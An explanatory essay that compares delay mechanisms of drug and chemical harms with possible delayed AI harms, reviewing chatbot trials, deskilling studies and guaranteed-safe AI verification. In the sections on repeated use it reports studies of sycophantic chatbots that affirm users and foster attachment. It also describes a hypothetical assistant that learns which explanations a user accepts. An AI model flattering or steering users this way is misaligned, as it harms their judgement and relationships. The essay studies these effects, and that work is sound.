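# Which AI Harms Share the Delay Mechanisms of Drugs and Chemicals

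## How drugs and chemicals harm late, and what an AI safety guarantee covers

Delayed harm is harm that becomes observable well after the exposure or action that caused it. Medicine and toxicology have long recorded cases of substances that passed their tests, came into ordinary use, and were found years later to cause cancer, birth defects or damage to wildlife. Since at least 2019, lawyers, researchers and journalists have compared AI systems with such substances, usually with asbestos or with PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial compounds known as forever chemicals. The comparison is relevant to AI safety because AI developers, like drug makers, give assurances about a product based on checks that cover a limited period. Such an assurance can be correct about everything it covers and still leave out a harm that appears later. Whether any AI harm is delayed for the same reasons as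 a chemical one is a separate question, and the answer may well differ from one harm to the next.

### Latency and the test of fixed length

Latency is the time between exposure and observable harm. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that asbestos causes, has a very long latency. *Latent period for malignant mesothelioma of occupational origin* (1992) drew on 21 articles and included the 1,105 cases that met strict criteria for diagnosis and exposure. In 96% of them, the latency was at least 20 years. The median was 32 years or more, and no case occurred within 10 years of first exposure.

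Suppose someone had tested asbestos in the kind of trial that regulators now expect for a drug. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions. Under it, a developer usually treats 300 to 600 patients for six months, 100 for a year, and about 1,500 in all. If none of the 100 patients treated for a year has a serious adverse event, the developer may conclude with reasonable assurance that the true one-year incidence is no greater than 3%. This is because, at a true rate of 3%, the chance that all 100 patients have no such event is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%.

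The asbestos trial finds no cases of mesothelioma and correctly concludes that fewer than 3% of people develop the cancer within a year. Enrolling 100,000 people instead of 100 would lower that bound to about 0.003%, which would also be correct and equally useless to someone who falls ill in year 32. The trial can be run without error and still miss this harm, because adding patients helps it detect rarer harms, but detecting later ones requires a longer trial.

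The guideline says that most adverse events first occur within a few months, but that some serious ones may occur only after six months of treatment, so it calls for a group that stays on the drug for a year. It also calls for a larger or longer study wherever there is reason to expect late effects. That reason could come from animal results, experience with related compounds, or the way the drug behaves in the body. This extra testing therefore depends on someone first suspecting a late effect, and testers who understand how late harms work know what to suspect.

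### Five mechanisms of delay

Some harms build with cumulative exposure, which is total contact over time minus what the body clears or repairs. Each dose looks harmless on its own, but damage appears once intake has exceeded clearance for long enough.

Dependence is an adaptation to continued use that leaves a person worse off when the use stops. The harm may not be visible while the patient is still taking the drug, so a trial that ends with the last dose can miss it.

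The third mechanism harms a later generation. A parent takes the substance and the child is injured, perhaps not until adulthood. A study that follows only the people who took the drug will miss this injury, however long the study runs.

Persistence is the continued presence or effect of something after its source has been shut off. It is more of a problem for the usual remedy than for testing, because exposure continues even after a regulator discovers the harm and bans the product.

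Finally, a harm can spread slowly through a shared part of the environment, such as a river or a food chain. Many of its victims never used the product and may live far from anyone who did.

One substance can cause delayed harm through several of these mechanisms. PFAS, for example, stay in the environment after the factory closes, travel in water supplies, and end up in the blood of people who never bought anything containing them.

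### Who has compared AI with chemicals, and for what purpose

The asbestos comparison comes mainly from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. In remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), he described machine learning as being everywhere although nobody had explicitly installed it, with possible latent bad effects that people might regret once it was "too hard to get it all out". The comparison thus covers both latency and persistence. He was talking about health care and wanted to slow careless adoption. Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* (2020) reported a later version, in which he warned that AI in medicine, done wrong, could resemble asbestos in having widespread effects that were "not immediately apparent". The article also included his example of image software that students fooled into labelling a cat as guacamole by changing a few pixels. That example illustrates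 a hidden fault rather than a delayed harm, because the software fails as soon as anyone tries the altered picture.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow also compares AI to asbestos, but he describes a different kind of harm. In a passage that *AI is the asbestos of the web* quotes, he predicts that firms will replace workers with AI that cannot do their jobs, and that the AI will disappear when its funding collapses, after the workers have retired or retrained. He calls this asbestos in the walls, to be dug out over generations. Asbestos does no harm by going away, but the injury Doctorow describes comes when the AI disappears, so his mechanism, if it is real, is dependence.

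Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, makes the fullest version of the argument. It begins with toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont, who realised around 1961 that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. Their later work also tied the chemicals to prostate cancer and birth defects, but DuPont kept these findings quiet. By the time public science caught up, decades later, the chemicals were in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Bogen thinks something similar is happening with AI. In her view, some harms are acute and immediately visible, while others will accumulate at low doses and raise the odds of injury across a population, without anyone being able to tell which individuals they injured. She gives the example of hiring, where an automated system that rejects a candidate outright is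 easy to observe, but one that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower can do as much damage over time and is much harder to notice.

She uses the comparison mostly to draw a lesson about institutions. Until the late 1960s, she writes, US regulation of chemicals and radiation dealt mainly with acute poisoning, which appears within days or weeks. Then instruments became able to detect substances at parts per billion, and research on low doses began to suggest that supposedly safe exposures were unsafe. Federal agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions, and both industry and public-interest groups sued. The National Academy of Sciences responded in 1983 with a report known as the Red Book, which gave regulators a common procedure.

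*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, defines the procedure's four stages. Hazard identification determines whether an agent can cause the illness. Dose-response assessment relates the size of the dose to the number of people who fall ill, allowing for things like age and lifestyle. Exposure assessment measures or estimates how much contact people have with the agent, how often and for how long. Risk characterization combines the dose-response and exposure results to estimate how much illness to expect, and describes the uncertainty in that estimate. These four stages make up risk assessment, which the Red Book keeps conceptually separate from risk management, which is deciding what to do about the result, including how much risk is acceptable and what it is worth paying to reduce it. A January 2021 copy of the US Environmental Protection Agency's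 website describes methods that still follow this 1983 scheme.

The second stage has given the most trouble. The largest animal study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. To estimate these smaller risks, they had to extend a curve far below the lowest tested dose. The Red Book's chapter shows five curves that may fit the same experimental data equally well but diverge at low doses, including one with a threshold below which the substance does no harm. Analysts must therefore also judge which curve is biologically plausible, and some of the choice remains an assumption.

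Bogen's main warning, which she draws from this, is that whoever sets the default assumptions controls the conclusion. She cites a May 2025 US executive order that told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the long-standing assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, although no new health data had prompted the change. She sees the same danger when an AI developer declares a model fit for release, because outsiders often cannot tell how far the choice of evaluation determined the result in advance. She therefore proposes investing in public-interest measurement, looking for cumulative harms as well as acute ones, deciding what risk is acceptable openly and separately from the science, and acting on harms already in view without waiting for perfect measurement.

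I would distinguish two things here, but 

Bogen's case for new institutions depends only on the science of measuring AI harm being as immature and contested as toxicology was in the 1970s, which is plausible. It does not depend on any AI harm sharing a delay mechanism with a chemical, and the essay does not measure latency for any AI harm. Even with PFAS, part of the delay came from a company's silence rather than from biology.

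Others have also borrowed from chemistry and medicine for practical purposes. In a *Science* article summarised by the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias call for public registries of technology harms, like those for reporting polluted waterways, and praise independent lists that rank chemical products by their potential for harm. They also accuse technology executives of using the slow pace of science to deflect responsibility, as oil and chemical companies did. At the workshop described in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), participants often drew an analogy with drug development. The report recommends the analogy as a heuristic for validation and for monitoring after release, but cautions that AI systems, unlike drugs, do not have a stable composition.

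### When two delays are the same

Two harms are only weakly alike if all they share is a long delay. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, ran without trouble for decades, and were then liable to fail on 1 January 2000. The delay between cause and harm was about as long as it is for mesothelioma, but the two harms have almost nothing else in common.

Two harms share a delay mechanism only if they match on three points: what carries the harm between exposure and effect, what sets the length of the delay, and what observation would reveal the harm. The old programs and asbestos differ on all three. In the old programs, a few lines of code carry the harm, the calendar sets the delay, and an engineer can reveal the harm by setting the clock forward in a test that might take an afternoon. With asbestos, fibres lodged in tissue carry the harm, the slow course of the disease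 sets the delay, and revealing the harm takes decades of following exposed workers, because the disease can't be sped up.

The table gives the answers for each of the five mechanisms in drugs and chemicals. The last column lists the AI harm that looks most like a counterpart to each, but these are only candidates.

| Mechanism | What carries the harm | What sets the delay | What would reveal it | AI candidate |
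|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative exposure | A stock of the substance, or of unrepaired damage | Intake against clearance and repair | Comparing harm with total dose over long use | Repeated use of a chat assistant |
| Dependence | An adaptation in the user | How long the use goes on before it stops | Stopping the use and watching what follows | Skills that fade while an AI tool does the work |
| Passage to later generations | Something the parent hands on | Time until the offspring show the effect | Following the offspring | Models trained on the outputs of earlier models |
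| Persistence | A residue that outlives its source | How fast the residue breaks down | Measuring after withdrawal | Copies, outputs and data left after a shutdown |
| Slow environmental pathway | A shared medium | Speed of movement through the medium | Monitoring the medium and the people who depend on it | Changes in public knowledge, jobs or institutions |

AI systems don't leave chemicals in the body, so their harms can match those of drugs and chemicals only in the role each mechanism plays, such as something that builds up and drains away, or an adaptation that does no harm until use ends. If these roles are defined too loosely, any AI harm will match any drug or chemical harm. The third question is the best protection against this because it turns a claimed match into a prediction. If an AI tool produces dependence, people should be worse off after they lose it. If careful studies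 don't find this, the match fails.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use a comparison in a similar way. They map the mechanisms of social media feeds onto conversational AI to decide what to measure, and they state that the mapping does not prove harm. They also say that safety work should not conclude that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. Their account of why slow harms are hard to establish also helps with the third question. If somebody becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Observing the person for longer will not distinguish these possibilities without a suitable comparison.

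We grade the evidence for a match as demonstrated if researchers have seen the effect in real use, laboratory-only if they have seen it only in controlled experiments, and argued if it rests on reasoning without direct measurement. We grade each claim separately. Researchers may have demonstrated a harm while the explanation for its delay is still only argued, and the harm's grade should not be applied to the explanation.

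The Red Book's chapter ranks evidence about chemicals similarly. The National Academies treat well-conducted studies of exposed people as the most convincing evidence, and animal experiments as the most common substitute. They consider comparisons of molecular structure, where a new compound resembles a known carcinogen, most useful for identifying substances that deserve investigation. A comparison between an AI system and a chemical is much looser than one between two molecules, so it can hardly deserve more weight.

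### What a guaranteed-safe AI system guarantees

The assurances discussed so far have been tests. A more ambitious kind tries to prove that a system is safe, or to put a firm number on the chance that it isn't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches and set out its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They criticize testing because red-teamers, the people who attack a system to find its faults, can miss serious ones. They also doubt that tests can support long-term assurances, because the inputs a system receives in use drift away from those in the test.

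Their example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening. One can infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, though the calculation used for the hundred patients gives a more cautious figure of three in a million. The inference holds only while driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them, the test no longer measures the current risk.

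A guaranteed-safe system relies on three components instead of test results alone. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

One of the paper's examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories order genetic sequences from manufacturers, and a few of those sequences could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease. The specification requires the system to reject dangerous sequences and accept beneficial ones. The AI system has to determine whether the risk of harmful use for a given sequence stays below a cautious bound, and a verifier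 would have to show that the system's decisions meet the specification according to the world model.

The world model is what makes this more than a check on software. Without one, a verifier can only establish facts about inputs and outputs: this string of letters goes in, the word "reject" comes out. With one, it can establish something about outcomes, such as whether anything the system approves could make people ill. The price is that the guarantee is now only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down where a regulator can challenge them. That seems right to me as 

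far as it goes, though an assumption has to occur to somebody before anyone can write it down.

The paper ranks verifiers by strength on a scale from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which means a proof short enough for a human to read and check. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated attacks on the system are around the middle. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can determine after a finite time how much of the space of possibilities it has left uncovered.

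Even at level 10, a guarantee's scope is limited by a horizon, a list of variables and a system boundary. The horizon is the period or number of steps that the guarantee covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could deploy a system for a finite time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They require the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification, but it need not be a complete model of the world, so the list of variables may omit effects that the specification leaves out. The system boundary separates the people, machines and organisations that the model describes from those it doesn't.

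A guarantee does not cover a harm if it would be the same whether or not the harm occurs. The one-year asbestos trial does not cover mesothelioma because it ends before the disease would appear. The DNA screen's guarantee could miss a harm because its specification is too narrow. Suppose the biologists who used to check orders by hand lose the skill over ten years of letting the system do it, and one day the system is unavailable. If the specification covers only the system's decisions about sequences, the proof remains valid throughout, whether or not the biologists keep their skill.

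## Harm that builds with repeated use

Doxorubicin is a chemotherapy drug for leukaemia, breast cancer and many other cancers. It also damages the heart, and a patient's risk of heart failure depends mainly on the total amount they have ever received. Doctors measure this cumulative dose in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²). Later reviews, including *Neprilysin Inhibition in the Prevention of Anthracycline-Induced Cardiotoxicity*, still cite figures that Swain and colleagues published in 2003. In those figures, the risk of heart failure was 5% at a cumulative dose of 400 mg/m², 16% at 500, 26% at 550 and 48% at 700.

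A course of treatment reaches the steep part of this curve quickly. In *Early Evidence of Cardiotoxicity and Tumor Response in Patients with Sarcomas*, 23 patients completed six cycles and received a total of about 540 mg/m², or roughly 90 mg/m² per cycle. At that rate, fewer than two more cycles raise a patient's risk from 5% to 26%. The sixth cycle contains the same dose as the first, but the previous five have already damaged the heart.

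According to *Cardiovascular Toxicities from Systemic Breast Cancer Therapy*, a few patients have an irregular heartbeat or weaker heart contractions during an infusion of the drug, and these problems normally resolve on their own. Chronic heart damage is more common, gets worse over time and is irreversible. It typically appears within a year of treatment, but sometimes takes ten years or more. A tester who saw only the first infusion would see either no problem or one that went away, and would be reassured in both cases.

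Doctors can, however, detect the damage before the heart fails. *Doxorubicin-induced cardiotoxicity in adult Indian patients on chemotherapy* covers people who had received 300 to 450 mg/m². Only 3% had heart failure that a doctor could diagnose from symptoms, but ultrasound showed impaired heart function without symptoms in 8 of 30. *Anthracycline Cardiotoxicity* describes an early analysis of more than 4,000 patients that put heart failure at 2.2%. That analysis counted only signs and symptoms that clinicians noticed, so it missed damage without symptoms. More recently, *Early Change in Area Strain Detected by 3D Speckle Tracking* followed 51 women through treatment and found that early changes in how the heart muscle deforms were associated with later heart damage.

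### Damage against repair

A simple equation describes harm of this kind:

D(t+1) = (1 − r)D(t) + d

Each use adds an amount of damage d, and a fraction r of the existing damage heals before the next use. If r is zero, damage grows for as long as use continues. If r is above zero, damage approaches a ceiling of d/r, where healing removes as much as each use adds. In that case, starting from no damage, the total after t uses is D(t) = (d/r)(1 − (1 − r)ᵗ).

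Suppose each use adds 1 unit of damage, and a person comes to harm when the damage reaches 60 units. The table shows the result at four rates of repair.

| Repaired between uses (r) | Damage after 30 uses | Ceiling | Use at which damage reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | None | 60 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.016 | 24 | 62.5 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 23 | 50 | Never |

With 1% repair, harm occurs at use 92, but with 2% repair, damage levels off at 50 and never causes harm. The dividing line is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%, and harm takes very long to appear at rates just below it. The repair rate therefore determines whether repeated use ever causes harm, but it is hard to infer from a short study. After 30 uses, damage in the harmful 1% case and the harmless 2% case differs by only about three units.

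Doxorubicin is close to the top row because the chronic damage does not heal. Patients differ in how much damage they can tolerate, depending on factors such as age, blood pressure and existing heart disease. This is one reason the risk across a population rises gradually instead of jumping from zero to 100% at a single dose.

Applying the equation to an AI system requires an effect on the user that corresponds to D. The effect has to build up with repeated use and fade slowly enough to reach a harmful level. People forget most conversations, friends contradict them, and a bad idea may be gone within days. Small effects from each conversation don't add up to a large one if most of each effect disappears before the next conversation.

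### The trajectory neglect argument

Researchers have suggested that someone who talks to a chatbot every day may gradually come to rely on it emotionally, grow surer of a false belief that it keeps endorsing, or consider a narrower range of views. The person's skills may also fade, though this is noticeable mainly when the chatbot is unavailable.

Li and colleagues argue that safety work tends to miss harms like these. They call this error trajectory neglect, which they define as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because assessments prioritize vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. In their main example, a user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no content rule. But over many sessions, the assistant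 may keep validating the same account and learn which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it harder to consider any other.

Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens. They add that repetition does not establish harm, because it can also strengthen learning or provide useful support. Advice is meant to change what people believe and do, so a change in the user is not necessarily an injury. An assessment has to specify an adverse outcome and then examine whether AI use makes it more likely.

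They also describe accumulation as more complicated than the equation, because the same exchanges can have different consequences in a different order, and one later reply can correct an earlier mistake. In the equation, d would vary from one conversation to the next and would sometimes be negative. A chatbot that validates a suspicion ten times and then talks the user out of it may leave no damage, whereas no infusion of doxorubicin reverses the damage from earlier ones.

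The equation fits privacy more literally than it fits any psychological harm. Li and colleagues note that details a user shares for separate tasks can become more revealing when someone combines them. D is the stored profile, d is what each conversation adds to it, and r is the rate at which the operator deletes old data. The operator could publish that rate. A large profile creates a risk, but it harms the user only if somebody misuses it.

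### What randomised trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode of interaction, such as text or voice, and a type of conversation, but not how much to use the chatbot.

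In their updated report, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of any randomly assigned condition on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have differed from the others to begin with, so this doesn't show that more use causes harm. The null result doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either, because every group talked to one. The trial compared kinds of use with each other, so it could not detect a harm common to all of them.

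Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested the idea of dose more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait, to vary relationship-seeking, which includes warmth, humour, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

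The warmer versions increased attachment. On 100-point scales, people who talked to them scored 6.0 points higher on separation distress, meaning sadness when conversations ended, and 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this combination as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They found it in 23% of participants and estimated that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

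This attachment did not make people measurably less healthy. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth had no effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference may not reflect harm, because the emotional-topics group were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, and the politics group were better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of something else that could have benefited people.

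The timing of the distress also fits the equation poorly. With a constant d, the equation predicts the biggest increases at the beginning, because there is little damage to repair yet. In the trial, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, but the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, drove the rise. That looks more like a reaction to an approaching loss than a gradual buildup.

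*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 participants in all, of AI that frequently affirms the user's views. In the three-week study, which used a representative US sample, people who talked to such a system became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. This is the best evidence here that flattery has effects beyond the conversation. But the study measured where people go for advice and how satisfied they feel with others, and it doesn't show that their beliefs became more false or their views narrower.

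Other experiments have found benefits or little effect. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), found that companion apps relieved loneliness, and Li and colleagues describe the relief as momentary reductions following use over a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion daily or, as a comparison without a chatbot, to play word games. The companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. A follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

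None of these trials lasts longer than about a month, so they could all have missed a slower harm or a slower benefit.

### Year-long studies and who chooses to use a chatbot

Two studies published in 2026 follow people for about twelve months, but neither assigns them to use or avoid a chatbot. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Using a single question about emotional isolation, they found that increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness. Isolated people also used chatbots more four months later, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly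 predict feeling more disconnected.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots with fictional or custom personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of a year. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so later, and those who used them heavily at the later survey tended to have lower well-being. Less time with other people in person explained most of that difference. These associations are small. Use that was one standard deviation heavier at the start was associated, through continued use, with later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

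Two features of the data weaken the causal explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't establish which came first. In addition, 63% of participants did not return, and heavier users were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically but acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from differences they did not observe.

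Zhang and colleagues also found that heavy chatbot use a year earlier had no significant direct association with well-being once they accounted for initial well-being and current use. If chatbot use caused damage that healed slowly, we would expect past use to be associated with lower well-being even among people whose current use was moderate. The lack of a significant association is weak evidence against lasting, accumulated damage, since the study could have missed a small effect.

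Harm could also build through displacement. Friends and family do much of the repairing, by disagreeing with a person or noticing that something is wrong. If a chatbot takes up the time someone used to spend with them, it may lower r as well as add d. In the worked example, lowering repair from 2% to 1% is enough to turn a harmless habit into a harmful one, even though each conversation is no worse than before. None of these studies tested this possibility.

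Self-selection can produce almost all of the same patterns without any harm from the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, but lonelier people choose to use it more. People who score 20 on a loneliness scale use it for 10 minutes a day, people who score 40 use it for 30 minutes, and people who score 60 use it for an hour. A plot of loneliness against use will rise smoothly and look exactly like a dose-response curve.

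There is good evidence that people choose their dose this way. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes research in which students who used chatbots for social support tended to start conversations when they were lonely or in a bad mood. Frequent social use did not necessarily leave them lonelier over time. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Replika, a companion app. Users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups, but people the researchers interviewed had often turned to a companion during grief, loneliness or a break-up. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, associates very heavy use with signs of dependence, but also reports that people who were lonelier at the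 start had worse outcomes.

Measuring loneliness before chatbot use helps, but something else could still cause both the use and the later loneliness. A failing marriage, for example, might lead someone to talk to a chatbot more in March and also make them lonelier by July. Folk and Dunn partly tested this and found that people did not use chatbots more after major life events. This is evidence against sudden events as the explanation, but a slow decline in someone's circumstances could still produce the same pattern.

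The same ambiguity affects findings about vulnerable users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. These people may have fewer friends to counteract the chatbot's effects, or they may have sought support because they were already unhappy.

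### Has anyone measured the dose or the repair?

Kirk and colleagues drew dose-response curves, and because they assigned the doses at random, self-selection can't explain the results. But their dose is how strongly the AI seeks a relationship in each conversation, while doxorubicin's is the total a patient has received. The curves also have a different shape, because attachment peaked at a moderate dose and was lower at the highest, where people found the AI less appealing. This is useful to developers, since Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to the peak. The curves show how a chatbot's design affects d in the equation, but not whether d adds up with repeated use.

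To measure how effects build with repeated use, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different total amounts of use. The closest comparison is between Kirk's month-long group and the 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. The odds of a participant choosing to say goodbye to the AI were twice as high after a month as after one conversation. A month with the warmer versions also raised belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 points, while one conversation had no significant effect. This is some evidence that repetition matters, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two groups, and two amounts of use are too few to show the shape of a dose-response curve.

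The repair rate is even less certain. One conversation with a warm version had no significant effect on wanting AI companionship a month later. Any effect may have faded, or it may have been too small to detect from the start. If 21 conversations contributed equally to the 5.8-point increase and nothing faded, each added about 0.3 points. Kirk and colleagues could not distinguish even their 1.3-point estimate for a single conversation from zero, so the result is compatible with both complete repair and no repair.

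Zhang's study includes 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. Recovery among such people could help estimate r, but they chose to stop, and two surveys a year apart can't show how quickly any harm faded.

It is fair to ask this much of AI research, even though doxorubicin's curve did not come from random assignment either. *Role of mitochondria in doxorubicin-mediated cardiotoxicity* describes the study behind the figures from 5% to 48% as retrospective, but selection is a much smaller problem there. Patients don't ask for more chemotherapy because their hearts are failing, and a doctor who sees signs of heart trouble is likely to stop the drug, which would make high doses look safer than they are. Biopsies also show the damaged muscle directly. With chatbots, the people in most distress may well choose to use them most, and nobody has found an equivalent of the biopsy.

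The match between doxorubicin and conversational AI has therefore been argued for but not demonstrated. Some parts of it have support only from laboratory studies, in which warmer AI increased attachment over four weeks and sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction with other people over three. In ordinary use, researchers have found that emotional reliance on AI is associated with lower well-being, but they have not shown that use causes the lower well-being. The claims that repeated validation entrenches false beliefs and that views narrow over months of use rest on reasoning alone.

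## Dependence that shows only when the AI is taken away

Denosumab is an osteoporosis drug that patients receive as an injection every six months. It blocks a signal that bone-dissolving cells need to develop and survive, so bones become denser and break less often. *Vertebral Fractures After Discontinuation of Denosumab* (2017) analyses data on 1,001 people who stopped taking the drug during FREEDOM, its main placebo-controlled trial, or the trial's extension. Their rate of vertebral fractures rose from 1.2 per 100 person-years during treatment to 7.1 after they stopped.

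Most of that increase is the loss of the drug's protection. The 470 participants who stopped taking a placebo had a rate of 8.5, so people coming off denosumab were no more likely to break a vertebra than people who had never taken it. Among those who had a vertebral fracture after stopping, however, 60.7% of the denosumab group had more than one, compared with 38.7% of the placebo group. As a share of everyone who stopped, that is 3.4% compared with 2.2%. The difference among those with fractures only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), but it fits the changes seen in bone. Within six months of a missed dose, markers of bone turnover rise above pre-treatment levels, and by twelve months the added bone density is gone.

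To show dependence, researchers have to compare people who stop using a product with similar people who never started. Comparing people before and after they stop is not enough, because anyone who gives up a useful product is worse off than while they were using it. A short-sighted person, for example, sees badly without glasses, but no worse than if they had never owned any.

A doctor who monitors a patient on denosumab will see good bone density and few fractures, however many visits there are. Follow-up after treatment ends can also miss the harm if it is too short. *Discontinuation of Denosumab and Associated Fracture Incidence*, an earlier analysis of the same trial, covered people who had received only two to five doses and followed them for a median of 0.8 years after they became eligible. It found new fractures in 7% of the denosumab group, against 9% on placebo. Case reports of vertebral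 fractures after stopping began to appear in 2015, according to *Trabecular bone deterioration in a postmenopausal female suffering multiple spontaneous vertebral fractures*, which describes a patient whose injection was merely late. The risk also seems to rise with longer use. *Mechanisms and management strategies for exacerbated bone loss following denosumab discontinuation* cites a multiple vertebral fracture rate of 7.5 per 100 patient-years after more than three years on the drug, against 2.9 after shorter use.

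### Lost skill, unlearned skill and lost fallback

When a hospital starts using AI to read scans, an experienced radiologist may get worse at reading them unaided, and a trainee may never learn how. The hospital may also cut the staff and procedures it would need to work without the AI, even if the remaining radiologists are as skilled as before.

Researchers need a different test for each of these. To find a lost skill, they can compare someone's unaided work before and after a period of AI use. They need to compare a trainee with trainees who learned without AI, because the trainee's unaided work may improve every month and still fall behind theirs. To find out whether the hospital has lost its fallback, they have to switch the AI off and count how many scans get read.

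### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the procedure.

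*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without it in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

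During the later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors achieved before they had AI, although this difference could be due to chance. A manager who looked only at the later months would see that doctors did better with AI than without it and conclude that the system was working.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that the same thing could distort the results of a randomised trial. If doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and using it makes their unaided work worse, that decline will look like a benefit of the AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this claim is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors doing unassisted colonoscopies had also used AI.

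The fall in Poland has other possible explanations. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because the country suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could make a large difference. It also has no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, so it can't rule out a change that affected everybody that winter.

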